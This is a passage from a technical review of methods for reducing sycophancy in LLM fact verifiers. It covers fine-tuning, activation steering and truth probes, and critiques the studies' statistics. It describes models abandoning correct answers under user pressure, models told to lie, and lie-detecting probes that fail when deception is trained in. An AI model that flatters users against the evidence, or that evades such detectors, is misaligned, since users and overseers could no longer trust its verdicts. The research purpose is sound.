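| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Resist pressure | −5.3 | −5.2 | +3.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Joint | −15.4 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Resist pressure | +4.5 | −6.3 | −4.9 |
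| Qwen3-8B | Joint | −0.3 | +0.4 | +1.5 |

Llama-3.1 trained only to resist pressure lost more of its response to evidence than of its sycophancy, which is a bad trade-off for a fact verifier. Joint training kept most of the reduction in sycophancy without weakening the response to evidence, but it did not work reliably across models. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B corrected 24 points fewer wrong verdicts after joint training, and Qwen3 barely changed. Ma and colleagues report the same trade-off after fine-tuning on the good replies alone, which is closer to Wei and colleagues' method.

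Some of the lost "updating" may not have been a response to evidence. Before training, Llama-3.1 abandoned 91% of its correct EX-FEVER verdicts under pressure and corrected 80% of its wrong ones after a note. A model that changes its verdict whenever it receives a second message would produce similar figures. Repeating the test with an irrelevant note would show how much of the 80% depended on the note's content.

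Beigi and colleagues also tested for over-correction, by taking 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and adding a hesitant user who suggested the right answer. Models trained on anti-sycophancy data accepted the suggestion in only 27% to 47% of cases, compared with 65% to 80% for SMART. Low acceptance is a problem for a general assistant but arguably a good sign in a fact verifier, as is a low correction rate in Seo and colleagues' test. The loss of response to evidence in Ma and colleagues' test is much more worrying.

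### Learning the template

A model can also learn to handle one kind of prompt without learning to ignore the user's opinion in general. Wei and colleagues saw the largest reductions on the two tests whose prompts most resembled the training examples, and smaller reductions on the others.

Beigi and colleagues ran a harder test of this on LLaMA2-7B. After training on examples where the user states a wrong belief, the model kept its correct answer in 8% of cases when the user challenged that answer rather than stating a belief, compared with 12% without further training. Changing the challenge from the usual "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" to a statement that the user was unsure but thought the answer was incorrect lowered accuracy from 37% to 17% for a model trained with rewards for correct final answers, and from 52% to 39% for SMART.

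A training set for a fact verifier should therefore vary the wording of the opinion, and make the verdict depend on the evidence and nothing else. For a claim that an invented singer is Canadian, four examples would cover the basic cases:

| User's stated belief | Evidence supplied | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is true | Canadian citizenship record | Supported |
| Certain that it is false | Canadian citizenship record | Supported |
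| Certain that it is true | Official record that she has only Colombian citizenship | Refuted |
| Certain that it is false | Official record that she has only Colombian citizenship | Refuted |

A model that always agrees with the user, always contradicts the user or always returns the same verdict gets two of the four examples right. Using an invented singer also keeps the model from answering from memory and avoids training it on false documents about real people. The test set should state opinions in ways that never appear in training. Otherwise, a low flip rate may only mean that the model has learned to recognise the template.

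## Steering a model's activations away from agreement

Unlike fine-tuning, which permanently changes a model's weights, activation steering changes only the numbers the model computes while it reads a prompt and writes an answer. A language model processes text through a few dozen layers, each of which produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). If agreeing with the user corresponds to a particular direction in this space of numbers, pushing the activations in the opposite direction should make the model less sycophantic.

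### From recorded answers to a vector

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Give the model prompts in which a user states an opinion, and sort its answers into those that agree and those that don't.
2. Record the activations $h$ at one layer, typically at the last token before the answer.
3. Average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other.
4. Add a multiple of this difference at the same layer whenever the model runs.

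In symbols,

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{disagree}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{agree}}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

Researchers mostly choose the layer and strength by trial, and their choices differ widely. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports that the effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct was largest at layer 8 of 32 and almost absent at layer 24. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) uses layer 24 for the same model, with a vector built differently.

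### Asking about both sides of a topic

Buchan tested whether a steering vector reduces only sycophancy or all agreement. The test covered 25 topics, each with two opposing statements, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round". In the prompt, Buchan told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, presented one statement as the user's opinion, and asked whether the model agreed.

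Testing both a statement and its reverse makes sycophancy easier to identify. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so it seems to prefer books, though the 90% alone would look sycophantic. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs, it usually agreed with both statements.

Steering cut agreement on those seven topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It cut agreement with correct statements of fact by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. The 14% figure seems to leave out the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model had accepted only 55% of the time before steering. Across all six facts, agreement fell by 20%.

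Buchan calls the vector non-specific because a vector that targeted only sycophancy would not make a model less willing to agree that the Earth is round. Testing only the false statements would not have shown this, because the model almost never agreed with them even without steering, so there was little agreement to reduce.

Buchan also rejects the idea that the vector pushes every answer toward "no" by the same amount, since agreement fell much more on opinions than on facts. But the model can be much more certain of one statement than another even when its starting rates of agreement are similar. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 3 for an opinion and 8 for a fact, or probabilities of 95% and 99.97%. With 20 answers per statement, these rates would look much the same, but subtracting 5 from both log-odds would lower the probabilities to 12% and 95%. The dinosaur statement fits a uniform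 push, because the model was least sure of it and including it made the average fall larger.

The prompt also mattered. Buchan repeated the test at half the strength on three sycophantic topics and three facts, using the vector from the casual prompt each time.

| Prompt | Agreement on sycophantic topics: before / after | Agreement with correct facts: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% / 41% | 100% / 97% |
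| Neutral | 5% / 0% | 100% / 70% |
| Expert | 2% / 2% | 100% / 93% |

A fact verifier's prompt resembles the neutral and expert prompts much more than the casual one. Under those two prompts, there was almost no sycophancy to remove, and steering mainly reduced the model's accuracy. Each figure is based on only 30 to 60 answers, but the 30-point drop is too large to dismiss.

### Why the vector also pushes against true statements

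Buchan compared the activations behind sycophantic and factual agreement by finding the ten directions along which each group varied most. The two sets of directions overlapped little, with a similarity of 0.15 (1 means identical), compared with 0.32 when Buchan divided the same activations at random. Yet each set captured about a third of the steering vector (31% for sycophantic agreement and 33% for factual). The activations therefore differ between the two kinds of agreement, but adding this vector affects both.

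Some of the difference between the sycophantic and factual activations may come from their topics. The sycophantic activations came from topics like pets and hot drinks, and the factual ones from topics like vaccines and the moon landing. A random division puts every topic in both groups, so it doesn't control for this. Comparing activations from some of the sycophantic topics with those from the others would show how much difference a change of topic makes on its own.

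The recipe itself gives a simpler reason for the lost agreement. In Buchan's prompts, siding with the user always meant answering "yes". As an idealisation, suppose the activations are

$$h = h_0 + s\,u + y\,w,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the answer sides with the user and −1 if it doesn't, and $y$ is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". If $s$ and $y$ always match, the difference of the means is

$$v = -2u - 2w,$$

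which pushes away from the user and away from "yes" at the same time. A better set of prompts would ask whether a claim is true, with a user who affirms it in half of them and denies it in the other half. If "yes" is then equally common among the answers that side with the user and those that don't, the $w$ terms cancel and $v = -2u$.

Steering can also push a model toward a particular answer letter regardless of what the letter stands for. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) checks for this by reversing the order of the options and measuring the size of the effect. In free text, the over-correction can be easy to see. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes "forced contrarianism", in which a steered model used double negatives and defensive phrasing to avoid plainly affirming uncontroversial truths.

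### Steering a few attention heads

A more selective approach is to steer only some of a layer's attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, had two small models answer factual questions and then challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained a simple classifier on each head to recognise when the model gave up a right answer, and used the classifier's weights as the steering direction. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate classifiers. The table shows how often the models abandoned a right answer.

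| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random vector in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Classifier's vector, whole layer | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Classifier's vector, selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The effective heads attended most to the end of the conversation, including the user's disagreement, which may be why steering them worked. In Llama, steering whole layers did no better than a random vector, even though the whole-layer classifiers were very accurate (up to 99.6% in Gemma).

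The improvement in Gemma is less convincing than it looks. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that Gemma abandoned 31 of 90 right answers with steering and 35 of 86 without it. We can combine the percentages with the published accuracy figures to count how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right after a challenge. With steering, this total fell from 64 to 39 in Llama but rose from 54 to 60 in Gemma, because Gemma also changed more wrong answers to right ones. Steering therefore made Gemma more accurate after a challenge but no more stable, and a fact verifier needs to be both.

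### Borrowing a skeptic's vector

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried vectors that other researchers had made for a different purpose. Each came from the difference between a model's activations when playing a role, such as a skeptic or a judge, and its activations as an ordinary assistant. They compared these vectors with a targeted one built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. In the test, a user stated a philosophical opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion.

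The skeptic, judge and devil's advocate vectors had, on average, 68% of the targeted vector's effect on the log-odds in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Changes in log-odds don't always change the chosen answer. In Qwen, the judge vector had 86% of the targeted vector's effect on the log-odds but lowered the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the targeted vector.

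Random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen. At the same strength as the targeted vector, they had more than half its effect on average, so some of the benefit may come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. Random vectors had a much smaller effect in Gemma.

Kelkar and colleagues also checked for over-correction in Qwen with eight true and eight false factual claims. With the skeptic or judge vector, the correct fact appeared in all 16 responses, as it did without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, three responses did not settle the question. These results are encouraging, but the test used only 16 claims, and a single AI grader scored the responses knowing which vector had produced each one. The grader also gave credit whenever the correct fact appeared, even if the response misleadingly agreed with a false claim. In fact verification, a wrong label is a failure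 even if the explanation below it is correct.

### Two models with no usable direction

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that predicts whether it will give up a right answer when challenged. They recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B just before the second answer. Where possible, they compared cases where the model gave in to one kind of pressure with cases where it resisted another kind on the same question.

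They scored each direction by how often it ranked a case where the model gave in above one where the model held firm, so guessing scores 0.5. An early test on 52 cases in Qwen scored 0.81, but only because the same cases were used to find the direction and to test it. With 1,536 numbers per case, a difference of means can separate almost any two small groups. The score was 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation. The full samples gave at best 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 minimum they had set in advance. The same method perfectly detected whether a prompt contained a challenge, so it could find a direction when a strong one existed.

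| | Genadi and colleagues | Kelkar and colleagues | Aamir and Bin Adil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 4 billion parameters | 32 billion | 1.5 billion |
| User's input | Doubts a factual answer | States a philosophical opinion | Doubts a factual answer |
| Source of the direction | Conversations that seem to include the second answer | Responses written in a role | Activations just before the second answer |
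| Where they steered | Selected attention heads | One whole layer | Nowhere |

These results conflict less than they seem to. If the conversations Genadi and colleagues used included the second answer, their classifiers could have been detecting an apology the model had already written, which is much easier than predicting one. Aamir and Bin Adil used smaller models and did not examine individual heads.

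They also did not steer the model, because their plan required a usable direction first. A direction that predicts nothing might still change behaviour, as the random vectors did in Qwen 3. Conversely, an accurate classifier gave a poor steering vector in the whole-layer test by Genadi and colleagues. A steering method therefore has to pass a separate test of whether it reduces sycophancy, however well its direction predicts it.

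### Thirty improvements out of thirty

Nguyen and colleagues report the largest reductions. They tested five models of about 8 billion parameters each on six prompt layouts, making 30 configurations. In each prompt, an invented expert asserted a wrong answer to a four-option question. When a model followed the expert, the researchers estimated how much each token had contributed to its answer, replaced the five most influential tokens with blanks, and used the average change in the activations as the steering vector.

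Sycophancy fell in all 30 configurations, in the best case from 96.1% to 25.1%. However, 25% is also what a model would score if it ignored the question and always answered "D". Each question appeared three times, once with each wrong answer. A model that ignores the expert gives the same answer all three times and, if that answer is wrong, it matches the expert exactly once. Its sycophancy rate is then

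$$\frac{1 - \text{accuracy}}{3}.$$

A model that answers 65% of the questions correctly would score about 12%, compared with 25% for one that guesses. At least ten of the 30 configurations ended between 24% and 27%. Nguyen and colleagues don't report accuracy after steering, so these results could reflect resistance to the expert, a loss of the ability to answer, or both.

The published formula strengthens this doubt. The vector runs from the activations without the influential tokens to the activations with them, so subtracting it should weaken the tokens' influence, but the formula adds it. This could be a sign error in the paper, or it could mean that the steering worked by disrupting the model. The researchers also tuned the layer and strength on some of the test questions, which would make the reductions look somewhat larger.

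Two other studies found smaller effects. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen2.5-7B choose between a principled and a sycophantic reply to questions mostly about personal and social matters. Steering raised the number of principled choices from 30 to about 34 out of 45. However, errors of hedged agreement, in which the model avoids contradicting the user by being vague, rose from four to seven. In a fact verifier, the equivalent error would be returning "not enough evidence" for a claim that the evidence refutes.

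Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into thousands of narrower features. They had a model rewrite its answers to be increasingly sycophantic, then switched off features that grew stronger at every step. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, this method scored 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a vector built to target sycophancy. The best anti-sycophancy prompt also scored 0.33 and is much simpler to use.

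### Valign and the framing of decisions

All the methods so far target agreement with a person. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, targeted framing itself, in choices such as which patient to treat first or which side should win a court case. They reworded each case to stress different values, short-term or long-term consequences, or vivid details. Their method, Valign, has three parts:

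- A prompt tells the model to step back from the presentation and let its core values guide it.
- A steering vector, recorded while the model describes its values, pushes its activations toward them.
- A projection removes the four directions along which changes in time frame and vividness move the activations most.

The projection could be the most useful part for fact verification, because it doesn't push toward any particular answer. If $d$ is a direction of length 1, the projection replaces $h$ with

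$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

If a change of framing only adds some multiple of $d$ to the activations, both framings have the same $h'$ and the rest of the model processes them identically, which makes the model invariant to that change. Real changes of framing will rarely be limited to a multiple of $d$. On Llama, leaving out the projection raised the flip rate for time framing from 13.3% to 45.6%, which was worse than using no method (30.2%).

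The table gives overall flip rates. Plain paraphrases have no deliberate framing, and their column averages the published figures for the three tests.

| Model | Plain paraphrase | Framed | Framed, with Valign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% | 32.3% | 21.1% |

Ordinary paraphrasing produced more than half as many flips as deliberate framing. For Llama, Valign brought the flip rate below the paraphrase level, which suggests it made the model's choices more stable in general.

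Hwang, Kim and colleagues report that earlier prompting and steering methods made framing sensitivity worse. Telling the models to be objective raised the flip rate to 51–53% in all three. But two random answers to a two-option question differ half the time, so the instruction may have made the answers erratic rather than more sensitive to framing. A standard steering vector lowered Mistral's share of stable cases, in which neither the choice nor its probability changed much, from 65% to 48%.

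Some of the reworded cases also change more than the framing. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A person could reasonably take down the first and leave up the second. A projection built from such pairs might also remove the difference between "slashed" and "reduced".

### What a fact verifier would need

Steering requires access to a model's activations while it runs, and companies that offer models only through an online service don't normally provide that access. The main steering experiments in all of these studies used open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the strongest current systems. Where access is available, steering adds little to the cost of running a model. Bohacek and colleagues estimate an increase of about 10% for their method.

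Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent. In Buchan's test, fewer than 68% of answers were usable at twice the main strength, and one of the role vectors made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth". Such failures are obvious in free text but easy to miss if the program reads only the most probable label, because even a badly disrupted model produces one. Checking accuracy on claims with no user opinion would catch this.

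None of these studies steered a verifier that had evidence to read. Shapira and colleagues found that small models use some of the same weights for a user's opinion and a credible report, so a vector that weakens the influence of the opinion could also weaken that of the report. The four examples with the invented singer in the previous section would be a good test of this.

Even a steering vector that passed testing would still have to be weighed against blinding, which works with any model. Steering would be more useful against loaded wording, which blinding leaves in place. Researchers could build a vector or a projection from neutral and loaded versions of the same claims, such as those in FrameRef, but none of these studies tested this.

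## Reading truth from a model's internal states

Unlike steering, a truth probe reads a model's activations without changing them. The probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether the claim the model is processing is true. Under pressure from a user, a model might answer that a claim is true while still representing it internally as false. If so, the probe could give a steadier verdict than the model.

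A language model plausibly represents whether a sentence is true, because the truth of a sentence affects what text is likely to follow it. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a model that has just written that the sun orbits the Earth. The next sentence is then more likely to describe this as an old misconception, so a model that tracks truth will predict text better.

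### From activations to a probability

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. The weights $w$ define a truth direction, since moving the activations along $w$ raises the probability. Researchers usually learn the weights from statements labelled true or false. The simplest choice for $w$ is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, which is also how researchers build most steering vectors.

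### A probe that needs no labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to train a probe without telling it which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs of opposite statements. Let $p^+$ be the probe's probability for "Shakira is Canadian" and $p^-$ its probability for "Shakira is not Canadian". Training minimises the average over all pairs of

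$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this loss zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the lower probability toward zero.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
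| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss but opposite verdicts. The method sorts statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better result, so the reported accuracy could not fall below 50%.

The study tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews and answering yes/no questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, probes trained without labels averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. The unlabelled probes' accuracy also varied about half as much between prompt templates as that of the models' own answers. This is encouraging for framing invariance, but it doesn't measure how often individual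 verdicts flip when the framing changes.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to lead the models into further errors. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so even with the misleading prompt it was more accurate than UnifiedQA's own answers were with the ordinary prompt.

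### Testing on a new topic

Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 labelled statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts to train and test their probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear probes. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With activations from the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. OPT reached only about 54% when given a few labelled examples and asked directly.

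That gap is due as much to OPT as to the probe, since OPT was generally poor at answering questions. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the probes scored at most 71%, even after the researchers adjusted the cut-off between true and false. GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored 84% on the same sentences when asked directly.

A few of Azaria and Mitchell's examples show that wording can affect a probe too. Their OPT probe gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 0.99 probability of being true. Misspelling his surname lowered this to 0.71, and replacing "basketball player" with the rare word "basketeer" lowered it to 0.05. OPT may not have known the word, but a fact verifier using this probe would still have changed its verdict because of a synonym.

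### Why the word "not" defeated early probes

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt both methods on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. Probes trained on labelled statements about other topics correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts. Their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing, on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53% and 60%.

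Contrast-consistent search did no better, at 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect the negation. In one of those layers, they assigned an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without "not" and 0.04 to sentences with it, although about half of each group was true. These probabilities satisfy both terms of the loss almost perfectly.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested an explanation for the failure of labelled probes. They studied Llama 2 models using simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. A model may represent how closely two things, such as Paris and France, are associated. The two are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe trained only on positive statements can therefore learn association instead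 of truth.

Training on statements together with their opposites made the probes generalise better. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. Probes trained to recognise probable text did badly when true statements were less probable than false ones, so the truth probes had learned more than plausibility.

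Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a two-dimensional account. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$, the polarity, be 1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. The activations are then roughly

$$h = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau s\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction whose meaning reverses with polarity. For positive statements, truth lies along $t_G + t_P$. For negated ones, it lies along $t_G - t_P$. A linear probe that has learned the first of these gives a negated statement the score

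$$\tau\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right),$$

leaving out the constant. If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the score has the wrong sign, and the probe calls true negated statements false. That would explain accuracies below 50%.

The remedy is to train on both positive and negated statements and keep only $t_G$. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds a truth direction for each kind of statement and adds the two, which cancels $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues' own probe was right on 94% of simple statements, and they report the same accuracy on 52 scenarios that were more realistic, in which the context led a model to lie. An author's summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 79% on these scenarios for an ordinary probe trained on labelled data and 73% for contrast-consistent search.

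The two directions appeared in models from both the Llama and Gemma families, but they may not be equally clear in all models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that some models lacked a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represented truth more clearly, especially under negation.

### When the prompt contains someone's opinion

A method that handles negation may not handle a stated belief. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) describes a direct test in which researchers added an opinion such as "Alice thinks it's positive" to the text a model had to classify. Probes trained without labels learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

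This can happen because the loss is low for any property that exactly one statement in each pair has, such as "Alice agrees with this version". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the general problem that contrast-consistent search removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the wording of the prompt, and treats the next most prominent one as knowledge. If a user has just said "I'm certain", the user's opinion could easily be more prominent than knowledge.

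Labels remove this ambiguity during training, but probes trained with labels can still fail when an opinion appears later. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others.

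They then asked the model science and maths questions, first on their own and then with a supposed expert's preferred answer. The test set paired cases where the model switched to that answer with cases where it kept its original one. If the model still represented its original answer as true, a probe should be able to separate the two groups.

The score measures how often a probe ranks an honest answer above a dishonest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55, and they gave almost no sign that anything was wrong when the model's answer flipped.

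One possible reason is that the model had guessed many of the original answers, so it had no firm belief to abandon. Yang and colleagues found that models give in far more often on puzzles they cannot solve. This can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained on the sycophantic answers themselves scored above 0.95. The activations contained information about the switch, but it was in a different direction from factual truth.

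Training a language model to be a chatbot seems to increase this separation. Factual probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the original versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

A fact verifier could repeat a check with blinding whenever a sycophancy probe flags it, though blinding every check would be simpler.

### Personas and long conversations

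Ying and colleagues also tested a persona by putting the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before true and false statements, which changes the framing but not the facts. They counted the true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones. On that scoring, a probe that tracked only the facts would score close to 0, and one that tracked the user's request close to 1. The factual probes again scored about 0.55, so the persona left them unable to track either.

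A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. This result is less useful for fact verification than it sounds, because to do well on the persona data, the probe had to classify true statements as lies when the user had asked for lies. A fact verifier would need a probe trained on the same prompts with labels that depend only on whether each statement is true.

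*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu et al., 2025) used a task closer to fact verification, in which a model labels statements "True" or "False" without being given evidence. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to be a dishonest assistant and answer incorrectly cut its accuracy on simple positive statements from 97% to 10%. Probes could predict the model's label under neutral, honest and dishonest instructions.

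Long and colleagues argue that the model keeps the factual information and reverses its answer in later layers. That may be right, but they trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the label the model had been told to give. A stronger test would be to take the probe trained on the neutral prompt and check whether it still identifies the true statements under the dishonest prompt, without retraining.

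The framing can also build up gradually. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Facts unrelated to the conversation mostly kept their status, but a claim that a user wants checked is likely to be the conversation's topic.

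Some probes ask the model a follow-up question and read the activations at its answer, so the wording of that question also matters. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the median balanced accuracy was 0.82 when the model was asked whether it had lied, and 0.79 when it was asked whether it had been honest or whether its answer was truthful. The best wording varied from model to model. A larger problem is that every activation-based detector in the paper did much worse when models were trained to give false answers than when they were prompted to. This matters here because sycophancy also comes partly from training.

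None of these experiments used loaded wording, though a filtered version of FrameRef would suit such a test. Training on more varied data might help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that using more than 40 datasets improved accuracy in new domains. But Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe can miss a kind of deception absent from its training data.

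### Comparing a probe with a neutral question

Using a probe is justified only if it is more accurate than the answer the same model gives when blinded to the framing, not just than the model's sycophantic answer. Many probing experiments already present each statement alone, so the accuracies they report are for blinded probes.

In the older experiments, the probe was often more accurate than the model's direct answers. Newer models are much better at answering directly. With a neutral prompt, Llama 3.1 8B correctly labelled 97% of Long and colleagues' simple positive statements and 94% of the negated ones, and the 70-billion-parameter version got 98% of both right. Long and colleagues built these statements in the same way as Bürger and colleagues, whose probe scored 94%. The models and exact test sets differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it gives no reason to expect a probe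 to beat a neutral question on simple facts.

A probe could still be useful as a check on the blinded answer, because it adds almost no computation to running the model. If the two disagreed, the verifier could search for more evidence. Like steering, this requires access to the model's activations. It would help only if the probe and the answer tended to be wrong about different claims, which these accuracy figures don't show.

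### Missing knowledge, new evidence and common beliefs

A probe can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Azaria and Mitchell found that their best probes for Llama 2 were right on 92% of statements about cities but only 69% of those about chemical elements. They suspect the training data contained much more about cities. The activations contain no record of the result of an election held after training ended, unless the prompt supplies it.

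Most of these tests gave the model no documents, so they don't show what a probe would do when new evidence contradicts what the model has learned. A probe that kept giving the old answer would be stable but wrong. The shifts in representations during long conversations might therefore be useful when a reliable document causes them, and harmful when the only cause is a user's insistence.

Two-way probes also have no natural way to represent "not enough evidence". A probability near 0.5 could mean that the evidence is weak, that the model hasn't learned the relevant fact, or that the sentence is of a kind unfamiliar to the probe. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) propose a probe with more than two classes, so it doesn't have to label every statement true or false. But the probe still measures what the model retained from training, while "not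 enough evidence" is a verdict about the documents.

The hardest problem is separating truth from what most texts say. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe could learn "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks" and still do well on the usual test statements. They found that one dataset labelled it true that humans have five senses, which many textbooks repeat but scientists dispute. Contrast-consistent search avoids bad labels by using none, but a probe that tracks what most people believe would satisfy its loss about as well as one that tracks truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief either.

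Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way the confusion could arise. They found that a truth direction can develop in a very small model because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so distinguishing true from false helps the model predict text. A popular myth that appears mainly in otherwise accurate articles could therefore end up on the true side. To check this, researchers would need to test probes on widely repeated claims that good evidence refutes, which are also the claims people most need a fact verifier to get right.
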